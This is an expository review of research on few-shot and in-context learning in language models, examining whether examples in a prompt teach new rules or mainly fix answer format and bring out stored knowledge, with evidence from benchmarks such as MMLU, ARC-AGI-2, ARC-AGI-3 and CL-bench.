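It is tempting to say that if a model succeeds only after its weights change, the rule was not in the weights before. But a prompt already acts much like a change of weights, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training*. Within one block of a transformer, the earlier text shifts the vector a for the current token to a + d. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, then

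W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = W d aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Adding the prompt therefore has the same effect as adding ΔW to the weights and leaving the prompt out. This change differs for each token and disappears when the prompt is removed, whereas fine-tuning makes one lasting change for all inputs. The difference between the two methods is therefore not simply that one involves learning and the other doesn't.

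The gains from test-time training may not require changing the weights. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) kept the weights fixed but adjusted the model's internal representation of the demonstrations. This beat ordinary prompting and was competitive with test-time training on several sets of tasks, including ARC. The model could evidently do more with the same weights than the original prompt had brought out, although the adjusted representation may also have carried new information about the rule.

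The number of training examples gives a rough guide to how much a model could have learned from them, since a few examples can distinguish between only a limited number of rules. If a model trains on ten yes-or-no examples and then masters a task with millions of possible rules, most of what it needed must have come from earlier training. Thousands of examples can provide much more information, so a large gain from them may mean that the model has learned something new.

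But this depends on the size of the rule. In the running count of binary digits, each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, so there are four cases. A hundred strings contain 2,000 steps, more than enough to teach the rule from scratch. Gemma's pretraining data must also have included many examples of even and odd numbers, so its perfect score fits either explanation.

A better test is to train on a rule that resembles nothing the model knows. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on the invented language's vowel rule, which groups *e* with *i* as Turkish does, and another on an arbitrary rule where *i* and *o* take *-a* and *u* and *e* take *-o*. The rules are equally long, and both copies would see the same words and the same number of examples. If the model learned the Turkish-like rule from far fewer examples, its earlier knowledge must have helped.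 If it learned both equally fast, it probably learned them mostly from the examples.

A third copy of the model could train on the same words with randomly assigned endings. Any improvement would come from learning the format, which may also explain some of the improvement on FewNERD.

The experimenter could also leave *e* and *o* out of the training words. The natural and arbitrary rules then produce identical training data, so the data does not show which ending *lem* should take. A model that still answers *lema*, and consistently groups *e* with *i* in other new words, must have had that grouping before this training.

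## Tasks that depend on broad knowledge

In all the tasks so far, examples had something to teach, even when the model failed to learn it. The invented language has a vowel rule, and the 77-page annotation manual applies to every passage an annotator reads. The questions in a general knowledge exam mostly depend on unrelated facts. Learning that the Nile flows into the Mediterranean doesn't help someone work out who wrote *Middlemarch*, and five solved history questions will seldom contain the fact needed to answer a sixth.

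When a rule produces the answers, each example rules out some candidate rules, and the remaining ones tend to agree more about new cases. By contrast, an exam of 100 questions with four options each and independent answers has 4¹⁰⁰ possible answer keys. Five solved questions cut that to 4⁹⁵, but for each of the other 95 questions, every option is still correct in exactly a quarter of the remaining keys, so a learner with no outside knowledge would still score 25% on them on average.

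### Rules and pairings

Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, compared the two kinds of task in GPT-2-large (0.8 billion parameters) and GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion). Eight tasks changed the form of an English word in a mostly regular way, such as turning *walk* into *walking* or the reverse. The ninth was to give a word's opposite, such as *cold* for *hot*, which no rule can produce.

Jhingran first gave the models ten examples in the prompt, then tried removing them. An add-on network with 2.6 million parameters took a compressed summary of the examples as input and adjusted GPT-2's hidden state while GPT-2 processed only the new word. Jhingran trained this network on all nine tasks and kept GPT-2's weights fixed. None of the test pairs had appeared in training, even in reverse. The table shows GPT-2-XL's accuracy on six of the tasks.

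| Task | Ten examples in the prompt | Add-on network |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense to *-ing* form | 89% | 84% |
| Present tense to past tense | 88% | 80% |
| *-ing* form to present tense | 36% | 92% |
| Past tense to present tense | 13% | 85% |
| Plural to singular | 48% | 78% |
| Word to its opposite | 80% | 35% |

The add-on could replace the examples when the task followed a rule, but not when the task was to give a word's opposite. Doubling its width and amount of training, and training it only on opposites, raised its accuracy from 35% to just 36%. A rule is compact, so one small adjustment can switch it on for any word, but each pair of opposites has to be stored separately.

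GPT-2-XL gave the right opposite for 80% of the test words after seeing ten other pairs, so it had evidently already stored many pairs of opposites. As in the earlier example of translating "goodbye" into French, the pairs in the prompt only had to show which task to do. Few-shot prompting can therefore work on a list of unrelated facts if the list is already in the model's weights.

The 13% score for turning past tense into present shows the opposite failure, in which the model can apply the rule but the examples don't get it to do so. GPT-2-large scored 18% on this task with ten examples, but 62% when one learned vector, the same for every verb, was added to its hidden state. A single vector can't hold a list of verb forms, so most of the ability must have come from GPT-2 itself. Jhingran tested only two small models from one family, on answers one token long, and acknowledges that a plain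 instruction might have worked better than the examples.

### Higher scores without more knowledge

Examples can raise a model's score on a knowledge test without teaching it any facts or helping it recall them. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 40% of the questions on a four-choice test and guesses the rest. It should score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. Now suppose that, without examples, 30% of its answers are in a form the marking program can't read, perhaps because the model writes a paragraph instead of a letter. If the program marks these wrong and they are spread evenly over the questions, the model scores 0.70 × 55% = 38.5%. A few examples ending in "Answer: B" might fix the format completely, which would raise the score by 16.5 points to 55%.

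More generally, if k is the share of answers the model has learned and u is the share of its answers that are unreadable, the expected score is

S = (1 − u) × (k + (1 − k) / 4).

The score alone doesn't show which of the two changed. If u had stayed at 30%, k would have had to rise from 40% to 71% for the score to reach 55%.

Effects of this size do occur. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models on questions about images, using a program to extract each model's answer from its output. The models included some base models, trained only to predict text, and versions trained further to follow instructions.

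| Model | Version | No examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Base | 18.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Instruction-tuned | 65.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Base | 36.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Instruction-tuned | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| xGen-MM | Base | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| xGen-MM | Instruction-tuned | 70.0% | 68.8% |

(The paper labels the tuned 7B model as a second 2B one, apparently by mistake.)

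Each question had between two and four options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would score at least 25%. Two of the base models scored well below that. Answers that the scoring program could not read would explain such low scores, but a lack of knowledge would not. With four examples, the 7B base model came within about a point of its tuned version, which suggests that the two had similar abilities all along and that tuning had taught one of them how to answer. The xGen base model remained 30 points behind its tuned version, so examples don't always make up for the missing training.

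The questions mostly concerned everyday scenes, such as how many objects were present or what someone was doing, so they are better evidence about the form of answers than about expert knowledge. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found no such uniform gain on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. Examples with written reasoning raised the Qwen3-14B base model's score from 70.1% to 79.1%, but lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model from 62.1% to 46.4%. That study counted a question as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, so a model could produce many unreadable answers with little effect on its score.

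Examples also do not reliably fix the form of a tuned model's answers. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) measured how often 20 tuned models gave an acceptable label. Including three examples in the prompt raised that rate in only 12 of them, and the improvements were small.

### GPT-3 and trivia questions

GPT-3's 2020 results show how much the benefit of examples can vary between tests of factual knowledge. OpenAI's researchers tested the model on three collections of questions, for which it had to write out each answer without looking anything up. They also tested it on three sets of multiple-choice science questions, counting the option to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as its answer.

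| Test | How GPT-3 answered | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | Wrote the answer | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | Wrote the answer | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| WebQuestions (search queries) | Wrote the answer | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| School science, easier questions | Chose from a list | 68.8% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
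| School science, harder questions | Chose from a list | 51.4% | 53.2% | 51.5% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | Chose from a list | 57.6% | 58.8% | 65.4% |

Examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score by 6.9 points on TriviaQA and by 27.1 on WebQuestions. The researchers suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the examples helped it adapt. An answer in the wrong style can lose credit on such tests because the marker compares it with a short list of accepted answers. If the list has only the town where a composer was born, an answer that names the country gets no credit. The researchers thought unfamiliar style might also explain the gain on Natural Questions, but that its detailed questions about Wikipedia might also be testing the limits of what GPT-3 had stored.

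The examples contained few, if any, of the answers to the new questions, so most of the extra 27 points on WebQuestions must have come from facts already in GPT-3's weights. The rest would have come from better guesses, since the examples showed what kind of answer was expected. The score without examples left out about two-thirds of the questions GPT-3 could answer correctly.

On the two sets of school science questions, GPT-3 chose its answers from a list, so it could not phrase them badly, and several examples added only 0.1 and 1.3 points. This fits the idea that the large gains on trivia came from examples showing GPT-3 what form the answers should take. OpenBookQA fits less well, because GPT-3 also chose from a list there and still gained 7.8 points.

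### Fifty-seven subjects

The best-known test of broad knowledge is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled from practice exams and other free sources for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question is about which damaged blood vessel caused a patient's low calcium after thyroid surgery. The five solved medical questions in the prompt would help with the anatomy only if one of them mentioned the blood supply of the parathyroid glands, which control calcium.

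Hendrycks and colleagues tested models with no examples or only a few because they wanted to measure what the models had learned in pretraining. This design makes sense only if five examples teach a model almost nothing about the subject. Yet the largest GPT-3 model scored 37.7% with no examples and 43.9% with five, while the three smaller versions stayed near 25% either way.

Unreadable answers can't explain the difference, because the researchers took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D GPT-3 gave the highest probability. Every question therefore got a valid answer, and u was zero. If GPT-3 either could answer a question or picked at random, the formula above puts the share it could answer at 17% without examples and 25% with them. But the format could still have caused errors when there were no examples. GPT-3 might have favoured one letter regardless of the question, or failed to match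 the right answer to its letter.

Another result suggests that practice in answering questions helps. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on other question-and-answer datasets, scored 48.9% on MMLU with no further training. This was higher than the score of a GPT-3 model that had 16 times as many parameters and was given five examples. Some of that lead may come from facts in UnifiedQA's training questions, but it seems unlikely that it had stored more knowledge of MMLU's 57 subjects than GPT-3 had.

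MMLU also contains many questions that depend on rules. GPT-3 could state the order of operations, with brackets first, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Nine of its ten weakest subjects relied on mathematics or calculation. In those subjects, a solved example might in principle teach a method that applies to the next question, but it can't do so when the question asks for a fact such as the blood supply of a gland. An average over all 57 subjects combines both kinds of question.

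### Expert knowledge in later models

Few-shot examples have sometimes lowered scores on tests like MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (2023) reports that including five examples in the prompt made GPT-3.5-turbo less accurate in Chinese, chemistry, politics and geography, and made a smaller model, ChatGLM 6B, less accurate in every school subject.

In *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract 18,127 results for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 1,737 papers. They compared scores with and without examples wherever the same table gave both under otherwise identical conditions. Examples helped most with coding and with tasks that involve images or sound, and helped little with mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that examples gave recent models little or no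 benefit on mathematics.

Park and colleagues also looked at the cases where examples lowered the score. Tasks that needed expert knowledge were the largest group, at 31.0%, followed by complex reasoning and emotion analysis, at 13.8% each. The researchers conclude that such tasks gain little from changing the prompt.

The 31.0% is the share of harmed cases that needed expert knowledge, so it doesn't show how often examples harmed expert tasks. If 31% of all the comparisons had involved expert knowledge, examples would have harmed those tasks no more often than any others. Ruling this out would require knowing how common such tasks were among the cases where examples helped. The figure may mainly reflect how many expert tasks researchers test, since expert knowledge also accounted for 31.6% of the cases where step-by-step reasoning, a very different prompting method, lowered the score.

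Correct examples can reduce a model's accuracy, as Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* with the simpler task of sorting film reviews. They replaced some of the 32 examples with reviews such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, sometimes below the score with no examples. Every example came with an explicit instruction, so the models had probably not lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues think the altered examples made reversals of meaning seem part of the task. On a knowledge test, examples provide few useful facts, so side effects like this could easily outweigh their benefit.

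### Questions about materials

A materials science benchmark almost directly compares questions about varied facts with questions about recurring categories. For *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, spectra and similar data. They wrote 994 with GPT-4o's help from figures in published papers, and these cover many topics. The other 506 come from three collections of labelled images and use the same few labels repeatedly. One task, for example, is to say whether a titanium alloy has a needle-like, layered or mixed structure. The researchers chose the examples in each prompt at random from the same source as the question.

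| Model | Varied questions, no examples | Varied questions, 16 examples | Fixed labels, no examples | Fixed labels, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 65.2% | 52.2% | 73.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.4% | 62.1% | 50.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.3% | 64.3% | 57.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.8% | 55.5% | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.6% | 50.5% | 44.7% | 34.6% |

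(The published totals for the varied questions are about 10 to 13 points lower than the scores on their separate parts imply, but the changes from 0 to 16 examples are similar either way.)

With examples, GPT-4o gained 2.6 points on the varied questions and 21.4 on the fixed labels. Two examples raised its accuracy on the titanium alloy from 60.3% to 87.6%. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that examples can bring out what the model already knows about the field. But a labelled picture of a layered alloy also shows what "layered" looks like, so GPT-4o may have learned the categories from the prompt. With fixed labels, an example can teach the model something about the next case because the same categories recur, but it can't when the next question is about a different material and instrument.

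Llama 4 Maverick is an exception to this pattern, since it gained 11 points on the varied questions. All of that gain came with the first two examples, as expected if the examples had corrected its answer format. When the researchers removed the images in a separate test, the model often failed to follow the instructions, which makes a format problem more plausible. Counting its unreadable answers would show whether formatting explains the gain.

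Even on the fixed labels, examples did not help reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 42.7% with two examples, rose to 78.3% with eight and fell again to 61.5% with 16. Examples can also stop a model from answering in a valid format. With eight or more, two versions of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, no longer gave valid options and scored zero.

Materials scientists scored about 89% on both parts. When GPT-4o classified 100 of its own errors, it attributed 71 to a lack of knowledge about materials. A model may misclassify its own mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, a handful of unrelated examples could not have prevented most of the remaining errors on the varied questions.

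### Recall or format?

Examples might still do more than fix the format, by making a model better at recalling facts it has stored. Training text comes from reliable and unreliable writers, and a language model has to predict both. If the model weighs the possible sources by Bayes' rule, correct examples could raise the probability it gives to a reliable one. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two sources, one that answers 90% of questions correctly and one that answers 40% correctly. It will then give a right answer a probability of 65%. The reliable source is 2.25 times as likely as the other to produce a correct example, so five correct examples multiply the odds in its favour by 2.25⁵, or about 58. This raises the probability of a right answer to 89%. The examples make the model more likely to use facts it already has, without teaching it new facts about the subject.

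This is only a sketch, but there is evidence that an ordinary prompt can leave stored knowledge unused. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, improved models' answers with no examples in the prompt and no change to the weights. They changed only how much attention a model pays to the first token in the text, which usually attracts a large share whatever the text is about. If a₀ is that share and aᵢ is the share for a later token, they replace them with

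a₀′ = γa₀ / D and aᵢ′ = aᵢ / D, where D = 1 + (γ − 1)a₀.

For example, suppose the first token gets 0.6 of the attention and two later tokens get 0.3 and 0.1. Setting γ to 0.5 makes D equal to 0.7, so the later tokens get about 0.43 and 0.14, and the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.29. A γ above 1 narrows the gap.

Adjusting selected attention heads in this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 4.5% in relative terms. The adjustment is too simple to contain the answers, and Han and colleagues conclude that it helps to bring out pretrained knowledge. However, part of the gain may have come from correcting a bias towards certain options, and in the main experiments they used solved questions to choose the settings. The result shows that the model had knowledge left to bring out, but not that examples in a prompt would bring it out.

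Dogan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. As well as examining the models' written answers, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options, a measure that depends much less on format. On common-sense questions, Idefics2-8B scored over 90% by this measure when given examples, a large gain, while its written answers hardly improved. The examples had therefore changed which options the model rated most probable. This could be due to better recall, but the model could also have picked up from the examples what correct options in this collection tend to look like.

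Changing the examples could separate these explanations. An experimenter could put five solved law questions before a chemistry question, in the same layout. The gain from the examples should shrink if it came from directing the model towards chemistry, but not if it came from showing the format. The experimenter could also give the examples wrong answers. In the sketch above, five wrong answers would make it almost certain that the text came from the unreliable source, and the expected accuracy would fall from 65% to 40%, although the format would be just as clear. A fall would not be conclusive, however, because a model might also infer that it is supposed to answer wrongly.

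The test could also include questions about invented places and people. No model has stored facts about them, so any gain on these questions must come from the format or better guessing rather than better recall.

An experimenter could also check which questions the examples turn from wrong to right, after first asking every question without examples in several wordings. Some answers will be unreadable, and the model will answer some questions correctly in one wording but not in another. If the gains come mostly from questions with unreadable answers, the examples fixed the format. If they come mostly from questions the model could already answer in some wordings, the examples probably helped it recall what it had stored.

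## Newer models and unfamiliar rules

If few-shot prompting fails because models are too weak, failures should become less common as models get stronger. But if the cause is that a rule is too far from anything in the training data, stronger models should improve on familiar kinds of rule and keep failing on the rest. Most of the language models in the experiments above date from 2025 or earlier. Even the reasoning models among them had trouble with unfamiliar structure, as Lepori and colleagues found with words on a hidden grid.

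### ARC-AGI-2

The largest improvement has come on ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 successor to the ARC grid puzzles. The solver gets two attempts to produce an output grid of up to 30 rows by 30 columns with every cell correct. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the rules require no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

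Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3% on the test in May 2025. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November, with the best Google and Anthropic models no more than two points behind. But some new models still fail, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 1.9% in October 2026.

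Part of the improvement came from more computation on the same examples. Chollet and colleagues describe a program by the company Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its solutions. The program raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The examples therefore contained enough information to solve many puzzles that the model failed on its own.

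### New rules or familiar kinds of rule?

Leaked answers could in principle explain some of the commercial models' scores, because ARC Prize has to send its 120 unpublished test puzzles through the companies' own systems. Leaks are much less likely in its annual competition, where entries run offline on another 120 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps entirely private. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before, and that four teams passed 85%. These scores show that a system can solve most of the puzzles without having seen them before, though they don't measure few-shot prompting alone, since the winners in 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training.

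Training on similar puzzles could still help, and Chollet and colleagues found signs of such training in Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as lists of the digits 0 to 9, but people who work with ARC usually see the digits as colours, with green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta in its written reasoning. Gemini had evidently learned a good deal about ARC in training. Chollet and colleagues believe this knowledge helps models solve the puzzles, but they can't say by how much.

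Results from small systems give some idea of what training on similar puzzles can and can't do. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, has no earlier training and learns from one puzzle at a time. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC, but only 4% in ARC-AGI-2. So a few examples, together with the assumptions its designers built into the network, were enough for some rules. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes about 25 short training runs on as many as 97,113 puzzles. The resulting models solved between one and three of 18 test inputs, and the original model solved two. This suggests that a large supply of similar puzzles doesn't automatically teach a model to solve new ones, although a comparison with so few test inputs could easily miss a modest benefit.

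In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such training teaches. Their company, Pathway, trained a 150-million-parameter model on ARC-style puzzles, excluding the test puzzles. The model then read the examples in each new puzzle without changing its weights, and solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC.

The researchers then wrote new puzzles that let them make one feature harder at a time. In one set, the rule was to extend a coloured cell to the edge of the grid. The examples showed distances of one to three cells, and the model got all 48 test outputs right at distances of up to eight. In another, the rule was to sort coloured bars by height, and the examples contained two to four bars. The model was nearly perfect with five bars, but got only 8 of 24 outputs right with seven and 1 of 24 with eight.

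On a separate set of 24 outputs with eight bars, the model got none right when the examples stopped at three or four bars. Replacing the examples with a set that included one eight-bar case raised the number correct to 13. The model had therefore not fully extended the rule from short lists to long ones. But it still failed on almost half the cases after seeing a list of the right length, so it also had trouble carrying out a long sort.

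These results fit the earlier experiments with linear functions, in which networks learned new functions from a prompt, but only within a family they had trained on. The ARC puzzles have different rules but share a format and a set of ideas about shapes, colours and positions. Since 2025, the leading models have become much better at finding the right combination of those ideas from a few examples. ARC-AGI-2 contains no rules built from other ideas, so it can't measure how well the models would do with one.

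### Producing an answer and stating the rule

A correct grid doesn't guarantee that a model has the whole rule. *PotARCin* (2026) tested models on the public training puzzles from the first version of ARC. Besides producing the output grid, the models took five other tests of the same rule: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. The last column in the table shows how often a model would pass all five if its results on them were independent.

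| Model | Correct output grid | Definition | All five tests | All five, if unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 87.6% of the puzzles but passed the definition test for only 66.8%. Every model passed all five tests more often than predicted in the last column, so each model's successes tended to fall on the same puzzles. We would expect this if a model grasped some rules firmly and others only partly, although some puzzles may also be easier in every respect. All models except Kimi K2.5 ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have narrowed the gaps.

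Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared models' ability to state a rule with their ability to act on it in HERO'S JOURNEY, a set of text adventures. In one, a warrior needs the right weapon to defeat a guardian. The prompt contains accounts of earlier adventures, from which the model can work out what each kind of guardian requires. For instance, defeating a ranger might require a colossal weapon and defeating a berserker a grey one, so a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon. The hidden rule determines which item to get in four of the eight tasks, and in the other four it determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

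The accounts always contained enough information to recover the rule, which rules out ambiguity as an excuse. To measure action, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the success rate by an efficiency score,

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of attempts needed to try every option and t is the number the player used. If there are nine options, a player who succeeds at the first attempt scores 1, one who needs three attempts scores 0.25, and one who needs all nine scores 0. The researchers also asked each player to explain the rule, and a language model graded the explanations.

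People beat the strongest model tested by 13% on acting and by 30% on stating the rule. Only seven people took part, so these margins are rough. The six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, were small or mid-sized, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Models' ability to state a rule correlated with their ability to act on it, but less closely than in people (0.54 versus 0.85). Some models did fairly well even though their explanations were almost entirely wrong. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models were copying items from the prompt. In one task, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did best when the prompt contained too few accounts to identify the rule, and got worse as the researchers added more. Their scores tracked the chance of picking the right item at random from those in the prompt, which falls as the prompt mentions more items.

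In most of the tasks, though, the two models improved until there were just enough accounts to identify the rule, and doubling the number after that made little difference. This is good evidence that they were learning more than the format from the examples. It also suggests that performance depends on whether the examples narrow the choice to one rule, not on how many there are.

GPT-5.4-mini also had trouble carrying out the rule. It scored higher when it only had to name the right item or procedure than when it had to play through the adventure, by 0.10 on tasks about items and 0.27 on tasks about steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. If anything, the scoring favoured playing, because a player who chose wrongly at first could still earn partial credit. Qwen3.5-27B also scored lower when playing on tasks about items, but it scored higher when playing on tasks about steps, where trial and error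 may have helped.

### When the prompt contains the rules

A model may also fail when the prompt explains the unfamiliar rules in full. In CL-bench, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, gave models long documents containing new knowledge, followed by tasks that depended on it. Experts invented some of the material, created some by altering existing facts, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks in four categories. The table shows the scores of the two best models in February 2026.

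| Category | Example of what the document contains | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | The legal system of a fictional country | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| Rule system application | A new programming language | 23.7% | 19.0% |
| Procedural task execution | A product manual | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 18.1% | 15.1% |

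GPT-5.1 had the best overall score on CL-bench, 23.7%, and the average for ten models was 17.2%. When Dou and colleagues removed the documents as a check, the success rate fell below 1%, so the models could hardly ever solve a task from their training alone. All ten models date from 2025, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored under 40% on ARC-AGI-2. We therefore can't tell from these results how the models that now score over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 would do on CL-bench.

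The average in the fourth category was only 11.8%. Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to discover a law from data than to apply one given in the document, but their more detailed results don't clearly support this. The fourth category also includes simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%. On experimental data alone, GPT-5.1 scored 31.1%, higher than its average in any of the four categories. Most models scored under 15% on new mathematical systems, even though the rules were in the document. The documents in the fourth category were also the longest on average, and every model with results reported by length did worse with longer inputs.

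Each task has a checklist of about 17 requirements on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. A model that met each of 17 requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 42% of the tasks. In one example, the document was a manual for controlling delivery drones, and the user demanded a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused and offered an alternative, but it left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or its destination. It met two of the four requirements, so it got no credit.

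In July 2026, Zhong, Li and colleagues studied such failures in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. In their tests, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. They separated requirements about an answer's content from what they call specifications, which are local rules about its form or the steps and checks it must include. For example, a manual might require a log to contain a particular warning whenever an event number is missing. A model that identifies the missing number but leaves out the warning has got the content right but broken a specification. Specifications made up 55.4% of all requirements, and 75.3% of the missed ones in tasks where the model missed only one.

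Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the specifications to the task or its document, so the models nearly always had the information. The document or task stated 71.6% of the specifications outright, and only 2.0% appeared solely through examples. CL-bench therefore mainly tests whether models follow unfamiliar written rules, and its low scores are weak evidence about how well they infer unstated rules from demonstrations. The scores fit the view that models often don't use the information they are given.

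Zhong and colleagues found support for this with a simple change to the procedure. They had the model list the specifications before answering, then check its draft against the list and repair any violations. The lists covered 94.4% of the specifications that the graders would look for, and GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.55% to 28.14%. Using the same amount of computation for general criticism did not produce a similar gain, and giving the model a list from a different task made it perform worse than before, so the content of the list mattered. But there is still a large gap between finding the rules and applying all of them at once, because the model failed most of the tasks even though it could list nearly all the specifications.

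Longer reasoning also helped less than it did on ARC-AGI-2. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% with low reasoning effort and 23.7% with high. GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored only 18.1% with high effort. It often lost track of long chains of cause and effect or broke rules stated in the document.

### Learning from experience

Models have also improved rapidly on two tests that involve playing games, but these tests measure something different from few-shot learning. A few-shot prompt gives the model examples that someone else has chosen, along with the correct outputs, whereas in a game the model has to decide what to try, work out the rules from what happens, and remember what it has learned. It can therefore fail because it explores badly or keeps poor notes, even if it would have inferred the rule from well-chosen examples.

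ARC-AGI-3 consists of short turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on it in ARC Prize's results for July 2026, after scoring 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Much of the difference came from the set-up, so the low score is weaker evidence than it first appeared that the model's skill was confined to familiar puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a version that preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With that version, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

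GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did much better in both kinds of set-up. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. With only its notes, its score depended heavily on reasoning effort and was 17.5% at the low setting. When it could also keep its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and at the maximum setting it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels.

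Astra's notes are more direct evidence of rule learning than its scores. Astra recorded how objects in a game interacted and wrote plans in its own shorthand. In a maze game where it could also run code, it wrote programs to predict guards' movements and checked the predictions against what happened. The notes show Astra working out the particular rules of each game, although OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, some of which are public. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules, as ARC Prize acknowledges.

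Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, is more complicated. The research group Epoch AI uses it to test whether models improve with practice, and as of 1 July 2026 they did not seem to. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening part of the game up to 30 times. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert could reach.

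The models tried few decks and wasted a lot of cards in play. An expert lost about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, the game's main form of damage, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and random play lost 3.5. A written strategy guide, which spared the models from discovering good tactics themselves, added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI took the results as evidence that AI systems remain limited by what they encountered in training, but warned that a different set-up might lead to better play.

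Generality Labs, a firm that Epoch AI hired to audit the test, made that criticism much more strongly at the end of July. Models carried only their own notes and automatic summaries of the conversation from one game to the next. The auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. They concluded that the test might measure learning but "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". Among other changes, they suggested making models reorganise their notes, warning them before each summary and giving them many more games.

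On its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, Epoch AI says it declined most of these suggestions because it wanted to measure how well models manage their own notes, and because 18 games had helped little more than ten in its tests. But its own experiments showed that changing a memory setting could affect scores considerably. When the automatic summaries came earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, which was about as much as the original strategy guide had added. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change.

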